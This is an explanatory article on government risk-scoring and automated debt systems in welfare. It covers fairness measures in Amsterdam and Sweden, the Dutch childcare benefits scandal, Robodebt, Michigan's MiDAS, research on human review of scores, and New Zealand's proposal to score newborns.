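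The method removes this association whether it came from biased caseworkers or from a real difference in how often applications contained errors. On the Amsterdam test data, it made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western nationals almost equal, as intended. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the live trial, the Municipality of Amsterdam claimed in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

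The model had already been wrongly flagging full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting by nationality substantially widened that gap. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

The formula implies that no imperfect model can be equal on every measure when base rates differ. Lighthouse Reports goes further and argues that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. Amsterdam's model did behave that way, but a bad model can improve on several measures at once, for example if someone removes an input that contributes only errors.

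Before the trial, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that even if the model treated migrants and non-migrants equally, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Calibration has the same problem, because an agency can check only the groups it has thought of.

### What happened in the live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than before, although it was meant to reduce the number investigated. Investigations of the people it flagged were hardly more likely to find a problem than investigations of those flagged by caseworkers.

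The model performed poorly partly because its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56, but it had learned its scores from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, if nationality and error were less closely linked among new applicants than in the old investigations. But the gender gap also reversed, and the city never tried to correct the model for gender. A change in who applied or in how investigators judged the flagged cases could have caused this. With only 1,600 applications, some of it may have been chance.

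The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers depends on how caseworkers had performed on earlier applications.

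Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that revealed a heavily biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

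Applicants still faced bias after the pilot ended. The city had tested its caseworkers as well as the model, which agencies seldom do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has biases of its own. This is a strong objection to the view that abandoning a model is neutral, but it is not a reason to prefer Smart Check, because in the pilot the model had the same biases as the caseworkers and flagged more people.

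### Sweden's secret model

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, has scored claimants with machine learning since 2013. Over three years, it refused nearly all of the reporters' requests, arguing that information about its models would help fraudsters. The reporters eventually obtained data from ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency. ISF had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but Försäkringskassan rejected that finding.

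The data concern a benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2017 the agency investigated 6,129 applications for it. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. The reporters had no access to the model or its inputs, but they had the result of each investigation, whereas Rotterdam had withheld its results. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* applied six measures of fairness. The ratios below compare the first group in each row with the second.

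| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The last three rows again show that the measures conflict. Among people whose applications were correct, the model wrongly flagged those with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish background. But its flags were more often correct for people with a foreign background, so an official who relies on precision could conclude that the model was biased against people with a Swedish background.

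The same defence does not work for women, because the random sample showed that they made no more mistakes than men, and the model's flags were less often right for women. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) uses a randomised experiment from 2006 to estimate that excess use of the same benefit made up 19% of women's use and 28% of men's.

The model selected about 0.5% of roughly 978,000 applications, so most parents in every group were not selected. The reporters estimated the size of each group from the 1,047 random cases, which makes the rates less certain than a full count would. To account for this, they recalculated the results on 10,000 resampled versions of the data.

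Ordinary caseworkers at the agency assume that an error may be unintentional, while a separate control department handles suspected crime. According to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024), the people with the highest scores went straight to the control department. Investigators there can search social media accounts, request data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours.

### The agency's own test of equal treatment

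Lighthouse Reports (2024) quotes Anders Viseth, who oversees the agency's fraud algorithms, as saying that being investigated is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency added that its models were more accurate than random selection. Anna Tenje, the minister for social insurance, gave parliament a similar answer in Socialdepartementet's *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025), writing that staff always check a flagged case manually before a decision. Manual checks protect people from wrongly losing a benefit, but investigations still delay payments, as Lighthouse Reports notes. A parent can go weeks without money while an investigator works through the file, and a biased model determines which parents have to wait.

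The agency had a procedure for testing equal treatment, which suggests it thought being selected put people at some disadvantage. Staff compared a group's share of the model's selections with its share of the random sample. The model passed unless the group's share had doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model would have passed if just over 22% of the people it selected were men, or about three and a half women for every man.

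Only groups that fail this comparison go on to the next, which compares a group's share of the selections with its share of the errors found. A group fails if the two shares differ by more than ten percentage points. This is a loose version of equal precision. A model that selects far too many women also finds most of its errors among women, so the two shares can be close even when the selection is very uneven. If a group fails this test too, the agency's lawyers decide whether to use the model anyway.

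The reporters applied the procedure to the 2017 data. Only people with higher education failed the first comparison, because their share had halved, and every group passed the next one. The agency would therefore have had no reason to change a model that wrongly flagged women 1.7 times as often as men. ISF had used a stricter standard, comparing each group's share of the errors found in random checks with its share of those found through the model.

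### Why Sweden withdrew the model

The reporters published their findings on 27 November 2024. In June 2025 IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, opened an investigation and cited their article among its reasons (IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). Försäkringskassan replied on 5 September that it had withdrawn the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing had ended, without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

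The agency did not accept that the model had discriminated. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, a spokesperson said it had stopped using the model in order to assess its compliance with the EU's AI Act. The spokesperson added that employers now report absences to the agency, which should make checks fairly accurate. Comparing parents' claims with those reports would be a factual check that doesn't require scoring anyone.

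Försäkringskassan still selects people by risk. Försäkringskassan (2025) called its risk profiles an effective tool and said it had made only limited use of machine learning to develop them. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes a profile for sickness benefit that compares payments with employers' reports, which is close to a factual check. It also describes a pilot that combines risk-based selection with network analysis to target a small group behind most deliberate overpayments. The agency reports that the pilot led to higher repayments and more police reports than its ordinary checks.

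But a police report does not show that somebody committed fraud. The agency referred 1,686 sick-child benefit cases to the police in 2022. The following year, prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, which had led to 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. In its published fraud estimates, the agency had counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate, without investigating intent. Under that rule, it estimated that nearly a quarter of faulty applications were deliberate. The share dropped to about 6% when the reporters required four days.

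Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, concluded in *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026) that the state's efforts to prevent ethnic discrimination in official decisions were not effective. It found signs of such discrimination at several agencies, in decisions about support and checks.

### Denmark and France

Denmark's public benefits administration, Udbetaling Danmark, has a data-mining unit whose fraud models use data on foreign ties and unusual households. According to Lighthouse Reports, the data include the travel history of a claimant's children and computed guesses about who is in a relationship with whom. Travel and relationships can affect entitlement, because some benefits depend on living in the country or living alone. But trips abroad are more common in families with relatives abroad, and a household can look unusual to an official because of custom, disability or the cost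 of rent. These inputs can therefore act as proxies for origin, much as language did in Rotterdam.

Amnesty International's November 2024 report on the Danish benefits system, *Coded Injustice*, warned of discrimination against migrants, refugees, racialised groups and people with disabilities. Its researchers worked on the system from May 2022 to April 2024. They wrote in an article for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the private contractor NNIT cited confidentiality when they asked about its agreement with the benefits administration.

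Annika Jacobsen, who headed the data-mining unit, said in an interview published in 2023 that she was there "to catch cheaters". She questioned whether a citizen suffers any violation by being "in the stomach of the machine". Like Viseth, she locates the harm in what officials do after the selection. Her argument is partly convincing for people whom the system scores and then ignores, though they may still object to an agency combining their children's travel records with its guesses about their romantic relationships. It does not address whether the system flags some groups disproportionately, and she offered no measure of fairness.

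Copenhagen chose to investigate only 13% of the cases that the unit flagged. City staff therefore spared most flagged people an investigation, which supports Jacobsen's view that the computer does not decide. The low figure also casts doubt on the accuracy of the flags. If staff dropped the other 87% because they found nothing suspicious, precision was at most 13%. If they dropped some for lack of time, precision could have been higher, but the published figure does not show why they dropped cases.

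France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also ranks recipients with a risk-scoring algorithm. Campaigners claim it discriminates against people on low incomes and people with disabilities. On 15 October 2024 Amnesty International and fourteen other organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop CNAF from using it.

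Lighthouse Reports obtained runnable code for the French system without the results of investigations, so, as in Rotterdam, the reporters could see whom the model ranked highest but not how often it was wrong about them. CNAF, which has those results, confirmed to the reporters that it had never audited the model for bias.

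## How a flag became a debt in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk model helped to choose which parents to investigate, but officials decided what happened next. Their decisions ruined thousands of families, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Officials who defended fraud models in Sweden and Denmark cited this kind of human decision as the reason a flag does little harm in itself. Dutch parents who had claimed help with childcare costs received demands for thousands of euros, sometimes tens of thousands, and officials wrongly accused many of them of fraud. The size of the debts came from a rule that had nothing to do with the model, although newspapers abroad often present the story as one about an algorithm.

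### The model and the population register

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households receive this benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Toeslagen ("benefits"), a division of the tax authority, grants, pays and reclaims the money and checks for abuse. For these tasks it takes personal data from the population register, including nationality.

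Toeslagen pays the benefit in advance, based on a parent's estimate of her income and the hours of childcare she will use, and works out the correct amount after the year ends. A parent who earns more than she expected has to pay money back, so repayments are ordinary and do not imply that anyone lied.

In the spring of 2013, Dutch journalists reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the country, entered them briefly in the population register and collected benefits in their names. Members of parliament demanded tougher checks. That year the tax authority introduced its risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as scoring childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. The model therefore predicted inaccuracy rather than fraud, with the same consequences for honest mistakes as in the housing benefit example.

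According to Amnesty International, the tax authority used Dutch nationality as a risk factor and gave higher scores to people without it. The model also adjusted itself as new results came in, which exposed it to the same feedback loop as the city's inspections in East and West. Toeslagen had a legitimate reason to look at nationality, because a parent who is not Dutch must have a right of residence. But that right can be checked directly, and a parent who has it is no more likely than a Dutch parent to have miscounted her childcare hours.

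Low income also raised the score. The tax authority admitted that it had used income as an indicator "at least since March 2016", according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*, citing the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with an income below €20,000. It also reports that the authority selected 90% of single parents for extra scrutiny. That is hard to believe, and the original figure was probably that 90% of the people selected were single parents.

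The link with income may have been real. The benefit covers a larger share of poorer parents' childcare costs, and irregular work makes a year's income harder to estimate. A model built to find large corrections would then correctly select these parents, who were also the least able to repay.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be chosen for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). These selection rates don't show how often the checks were mistaken in each group.

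The data protection authority judged whether the tax authority had a lawful reason to use the data, so it did not need error rates. It found that treating dual nationality as a potential risk was illegal and discriminatory. The tax authority had also kept records of the second nationality of some 1.4 million Dutch citizens years after it should have deleted them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed a fine of €2.75 million. The tax authority had stopped using the model in July 2020, after a report by the consultancy KPMG.

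### From a missing receipt to the whole benefit

An official had to review every flagged application by hand, but Amnesty International found that nobody told the reviewer why the score was high. Toeslagen suspended the benefit while it investigated. Parents then had to produce contracts, timesheets and proof of every payment, sometimes for several years, without knowing what the official suspected. Some asked what they had done wrong and went years without an answer.

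Parents pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and officials treated this contribution as a condition of the whole benefit. For example, if a year's childcare cost €12,000 and the state covered 90%, the parent owed the remaining €1,200. If she could prove that she had paid only €1,000 of it, Toeslagen could have counted only the €11,800 in proven costs. Her benefit would then have fallen from €10,800 to €10,620, and she would have owed €180. Instead, Toeslagen decided that she had no right to any benefit that year and reclaimed the full €10,800, sixty times as much.

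The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the law left room for a proportionate amount. The harshness therefore came partly from parliament, which wrote a strict law, partly from officials, who chose the strictest reading, and partly from judges, who accepted it.

A second label made the debt harder to pay. If officials decided that a parent had acted with "intent or gross negligence", they refused her a repayment plan that matched her income. They also deducted the debt from her other benefits, including those for rent and health insurance.

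In a judgment of 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague described how this accumulates. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the tax authority reclaimed childcare benefit from one mother for 2007 and for each year from 2011 to 2017. It took some of the money directly and deducted the rest from new childcare payments, housing benefit, health insurance benefit and child benefit. She could no longer pay for childcare or rent from what remained, so each recovery made the next one harder to bear, which the court called a snowball effect. According to van Arendonk (2026), in *Rechter oordeelt*, more than €200,000 was reclaimed or withheld over eight years, and the family lost its home twice. The court considered the case exceptional even within the scandal.

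### Families whom no score selected

Officials also investigated parents in groups. From 2013 a special team looked for childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud, and Toeslagen could stop the benefits of all the parents who used a suspected agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the case of 232 families who had used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Toeslagen had stopped their payments before it established anything about the individual families, and they waited years for decisions on their objections. As in risk profiling, parents became suspects because of other people's conduct, but here an official made the selection.

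Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, was among the officials who warned early that parents were being wronged, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Her superiors did not act on the warning. She is now the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage.

The tax authority also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, the Fraud Signalling Facility, that covered all kinds of tax and benefits. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that about 270,000 people were on it when the authority shut it down in 2020. People could be listed without proof, for example after a tip or an unanswered question. Most did not know they were on the list, and some lost access to a payment plan or debt relief because of it. The consultancy PwC, which examined the list for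 the finance ministry, found that officials had passed information from it to other public bodies. The data protection authority found six breaches of privacy law and fined the ministry €3.7 million.

### What the model caused and what the rule caused

An invented example can separate the effects of selection from those of the penalty. Suppose Toeslagen checks 1,000 parents, of whom 100 have a small error like the missing €200 if it picks them at random, and 300 do if it uses a model.

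| | Random selection | Selection by model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 1,000 checks | 100 | 300 |
| Total reclaimed if an error costs the whole benefit | €1,080,000 | €3,240,000 |
| Total reclaimed if parents repay only the error | €18,000 | €54,000 |

In this example, selecting families with the model instead of a lottery triples the total debt, and the strict rule multiplies it by sixty. Under that rule, a more accurate model does more harm because it finds more parents whose small mistakes lead to ruinous debts. Even with a lottery, 100 families would each have owed €10,800.

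The model determined which people were subjected to the strict rule. If it flags one group twice as often as another that makes mistakes at the same rate, the first group bears twice as many of the debts. A high score also gave officials a reason for suspicion but no fact to test, which probably made them more willing to read a missing receipt as a sign of deceit. How much it changed their judgement is unknown.

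Official inquiries mostly blamed institutions. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and a later inquiry reported in February 2024 after studying decades of fraud policy. Its chair, Michiel van Nispen, said that those in power were "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights" (DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)). The inquiry also criticised parliament and the press for creating the hype about fraud. It may not have seen all the evidence, because officials never shared a store of sensitive documents that has since come to light at the finance ministry. An independent investigation into that store was under way in October 2026.

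Amnesty International gives the technology more weight. It argues that the tax authority had to show that its system was efficient, which gave it an incentive to reclaim as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true. This argument supports the inquiry's account as much as it competes with it, because the incentive came from the way ministers financed the fight against fraud. Amnesty International adds that an institution under such pressure will use a score as a justification.

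### Compensation by late 2026

The state set up a recovery operation that parents could join until the end of 2023. The amounts below come from the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), and the state secretary's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

| At the end of 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
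| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award after full assessment | about €40,400 |
| Parents awarded more than €90,000 | 1,864 |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |
| Total cost of the operation so far | about €6.9 billion |

By October 2026 the number of recognised parents had risen to about 44,000, and the budget was approaching €12 billion. Awards to parents in the first rounds account for just over €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion spent. The operation also pays off debts, compensates children and former partners, and funds municipal support and its own staff.

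A parent receives 25% of the amount she wrongly lost as compensation for material harm, plus €500 for every half-year the problem lasted. A parent who lost €20,000 and waited ten years would get €5,000 and €10,000 under these rules. Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000 in all, and about 60% received exactly that. Parents with larger losses can apply for additional damages. By March 2026, about 19,000 had applied, and 3,300 of them had finished the procedure. One of the bodies that handles these claims was closing about 300 a month in September, and it needs to close 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026)).

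The operation has also been slow to meet its own deadlines, though parents had lost a year's benefit for smaller failures. Courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those dates.

Recognising victims also means classifying people from incomplete files, and officials have made errors in both directions. The first quick check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of all recognised victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the error delayed help for real victims. If NRC's figure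 is right, at most about 24,000 of the 44,000 recognised parents were victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money. After the scandal, officials may well have preferred to pay some people who were not victims rather than risk refusing real ones.

### Children taken into care

Parents in severe debt also feared losing their children, and many did. Statistics Netherlands linked the list of recognised parents to child protection records and counted about 2,000 children whom the authorities placed outside the home between 2015 and 2021. The number caused an outcry, but it could not show how many of them would have stayed at home without the scandal.

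In November 2022 the statisticians published a study that used the registers to compare affected families with similar ones the tax authority had not wronged. The families were matched on income, household type and other recorded characteristics. Affected families came into contact with child protection more often than other families who received the benefit, but no more often than the similar families. The researchers found no evidence that the scandal had raised the share of children subject to protection measures.

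This study uses for statistics the same kind of records that the tax authority had used against people. It is better evidence than the raw count, but it would underestimate the harm if it included parents whom the ministry had wrongly recognised as victims. Suppose the scandal raised the share of children in care from 2% to 3% in the families it harmed, and half of the recognised families were unharmed. The share for the whole group would then be 2.5%, and the measured effect would be half the true one. Comparing recognised families with similar families can also hide harm if debt had already changed the characteristics used for matching, such as income.

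Even if the average effect were zero, a debt could still have led to the removal of a particular child. The court in The Hague considered a similar question of individual harm for the children of the mother who lost €200,000. The state argued that it had wronged only her. The court agreed that the rules on benefits protect the parent who applies, but held that the state also has an unwritten duty of care, which the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child extends to children who depend on the family's income. The state could foresee the family's distress, so it has to compensate the children. The court has not yet set an amount, partly because there are signs that other problems in the family also did harm, and it stressed that the ruling does not cover all affected children.

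The government had promised to have all the files on children taken into care reassessed. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that parents learned in September 2026 that this would not happen for the time being.

### Robodebt and the averaging error

Australia produced a similar disaster without a predictive model. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and claimants report their earnings for that fortnight. The tax office records what employers paid each person over the year. For years Centrelink had compared the two, and its staff asked employers for payslips when the figures did not match. From 2015 the government automated the procedure under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

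The two records cover different periods, so unless the claimant supplied payslips, the computer divided the year's earnings by 26 to get fortnightly figures. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year (A$2,000 a fortnight), then lose her job and claim benefit for the second half, truthfully reporting no income.

| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | A$0 |
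| What she reported to Centrelink | nothing, as she had no claim | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |

Under the rules for the main unemployment benefit in 2016, the first A$104 of income in a fortnight made no difference. The next A$150 reduced the payment by 50 cents in the dollar, and anything above that by 60 cents. An income of A$1,000 therefore cut the benefit by:

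150 × 0.50 + 746 × 0.60 = A$522.60

The full benefit for a single person was about A$528 a fortnight, so the system calculated that she should have received only about A$5. Over 13 fortnights, this produced a "debt" of almost A$6,800, although she had been entitled to all of that money. Centrelink often added a 10% fee.

Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, and people with steady jobs rarely claim unemployment benefit. The errors therefore fell on the people the benefit was for, such as casual workers, students and those who had lost a job during the year. Software in Telangana had treated a probable match between two records as a fact, whereas Robodebt used the right person's correct yearly total but assumed it was earned evenly across the year.

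Officials knew the method was legally doubtful. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that it had no legal basis without new legislation. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method on other people. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund the money.

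A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the cabinet approved the proposal, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denied. The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence. The commission also calculated that, before the court cases, the scheme had cost several hundred million dollars more than it lawfully recovered.

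Those cases led to two settlements. The first, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in 2025, after the commission's evidence had shown how much officials knew. The court approved that payment in June 2026, bringing the government's total cost above A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)). About 125,000 people are due a share, which would average A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a plan to exempt the payments from tax and from the income test for benefits, which parliament passed in September 2026 (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). Without the exemption, Centrelink could have counted the compensation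 as income and reduced victims' benefits again.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The US state of Michigan automated accusations of fraud. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for mismatches between claimants' records and those of employers. In some cases it spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. It then sent the claimant an online questionnaire, and treated anyone who did not reply within ten days, or who gave the wrong reply, as having committed fraud. Many of these people had stopped claiming long before and no longer looked at their accounts. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

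Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015, which gives a rare measurement of how often such a system is wrong.

| | Findings reviewed | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

About 34,000 people in the first row had done nothing to justify the finding. Accusations seem to have been wrong much less often when an agency employee was involved, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases and the rows are not strictly comparable. Even with an employee involved, more than two in five accusations were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a claim by people whose money it had seized.

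### When the claimant has to prove the agency wrong

MiDAS, Robodebt and Toeslagen all turned a discrepancy into a debt unless the claimant disproved it. Normally an authority that demands money has to show that someone owes it. Under Robodebt, Centrelink asked people for payslips up to seven years old, from employers that might have closed, although it had the power to ask the employers itself.

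In the housing benefit example, the city flagged 1,000 people, of whom 300 had an incorrect claim and 700 a correct one. Suppose it presumes that all of them owe money unless they can show otherwise, and 20% of the 700 cannot find the papers to do so. It then sends 440 demands, 140 of them (32%) to people who owe nothing. If half of the 700 cannot find the papers, 350 of the 650 demands are false. People are more likely to have trouble proving their claim if they move often, read the language badly or are ill, so they receive more of the false demands even when the flags are spread evenly.

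The city will not notice, because its files will record 440 incorrect claims and a precision of 44% instead of the true 30%. Treating people worse will therefore make the model appear more precise.

People can answer an accusation only if they know what it is. The Dutch reviewers did not know why a score was high, so they could not have told the parents. The first Robodebt letters asked people to confirm their yearly income without explaining that the computer would average it, and they left out the number of the helpline for such cases. In Michigan, the notice often went to an account that nobody opened.

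### Whether reviewers correct the score

All three governments could point to staff with the power to intervene, as Försäkringskassan did in Sweden. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this kind of human oversight in an experiment published in 2019, in which online volunteers predicted whether American defendants would fail to appear in court or reoffend. Volunteers who saw a computer's risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not tell when the score was wrong, and they used it in a way that tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

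Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made a personnel decision with the help of a prediction, and the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm about as often as the human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they were more likely to follow the advice when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the publicity had made officials more careful.

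There is also evidence that reviewers can catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave the staff some wrong risk scores. They did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

The difference probably lies in what the reviewers could see. The Allegheny staff had the caller's account and the family's history, which did not depend on the score. Green and Chen's volunteers had a short description of a stranger. The Dutch official had a parent's file with a high score and no explanation for it, and worked in an organisation that rewarded recoveries. Experiments also leave out the pressures of work. An inspector may have to explain why she cleared a fraudster, but rarely why she asked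 an honest parent for more papers. In Copenhagen, staff dropped 87% of the flagged cases and do not seem to have been punished for it.

Human review thus protects claimants poorly if the reviewer can only agree or disagree with a number. It would protect them better if the reviewer had to write down a fact about the claimant, such as an undeclared wage, before anyone stopped a payment. This rule would have protected most of the parents in the Netherlands, but it would not have been enough in Australia, where officials treated a claimant's average income as a fact.

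### Suspicion that outlasts the investigation

The fraud list and the label of "intent or gross negligence" let one official's suspicion affect decisions by others. An official who saw the entry could not easily tell whether it rested on a conviction or on a phone call. If three agencies act on the same unproven entry without checking it, they will seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, and correcting the original file will not correct any copies they hold.

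The Dutch state has now settled about 99% of the public debts that parents reported and has decided nearly all applications about private ones. But the mother in the court case had to use all of her compensation, nearly €200,000, to pay off her debts. Her children, who were evicted twice while growing up, each received between €6,000 and €8,000 under a separate scheme.

Amnesty International lists psychological distress, stigma and loss of trust in public institutions among the harms of risk profiling, and adds that monitoring can have a chilling effect on already marginalised communities. Some people will plausibly stop claiming money they are entitled to. Parents who had to repay €10,800 over a receipt have good reason to avoid childcare benefit, as do neighbours who saw it happen.

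There is less evidence on whether fear of accusation keeps people from claiming benefits than there is on the debts. The best measurement is of the burden of dealing with an automated system, not of that fear. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer studied Indiana, which in 2007 began replacing local caseworkers with call centres and remote processing of applications, in some counties before others. After a year, about 15% fewer people received food assistance in the counties with the new system than would have been expected without it. Many of those who dropped out were still eligible. In the Netherlands, the labour inspectorate estimated in 2021 that about 35% of households entitled to social assistance did not claim it. It could not say how many stayed away out of fear of checks, and others do not know about the benefit or do not want it.

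Researchers could use registers to help separate these reasons. They could compare the later claims of families who had faced a wrongful debt with those of similar families who had not, as Statistics Netherlands did for children in care. They would need a reliable record of whom the state had wronged, and NRC's report suggests that the list of recognised parents is unreliable.

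## Does scoring do less harm when the aim is to help?

The Dutch parents suffered most from what officials did after they were flagged. A state could keep the scores but respond to a high one with an offer of help. Many people who would forbid risk scores in fraud checks accept them for this purpose, because a family wrongly flagged for support seems to lose nothing. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) makes this assumption in its mathematics, treating a false positive in unemployment assistance or poverty relief as harmless. The assumption is harder to defend in child protection, where the authority that offers help can also take a child away.

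### New Zealand's plan to score newborns

In 2012 the New Zealand government proposed linking official records to estimate each child's risk of abuse or neglect. Officials would pass the names of children whose estimated risk was above a threshold to a local team, which might visit the family and offer support. The aim was to reach families before their problems became serious enough for compulsory measures.

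The Ministry of Social Development's *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) tested a predictive model on children born in 2007, using birth, benefit, child protection and sentencing records. Referring the 5% of babies with the highest scores would have meant 3,114 referrals. By age five, 951 of these children (31%) had an official finding of maltreatment and 2,163 did not. About 5% of babies referred at random would have had such a finding, so the model was an improvement. It would still have missed about 2,000 children with a finding, roughly two-thirds of the total. Nobody could calculate its true accuracy, because much abuse goes undetected.

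The model relied heavily on contact with the state. Its main predictors were how long a parent had received benefits, whether child protection services had dealt with earlier children, and whether they had dealt with the parent as a child. A woman whose parents had neglected her could therefore start motherhood with a higher score. Parents were on benefits in 92% of the families with the 3,000 highest scores, compared with 79% of the families where officials had found maltreatment by age two.

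Officials then drafted a study that would have scored all of the roughly 60,000 babies born in 2015 and checked two years later which had come to harm. The social development minister, Anne Tolley, wrote on the briefing paper, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". Her refusal became public in July 2015. Russell Wills, the Children's Commissioner, said no ethics committee would accept a plan not to intervene when the risk was high, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). In *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, the ministry replied that every child would have received the usual services and that the study had been only one option.

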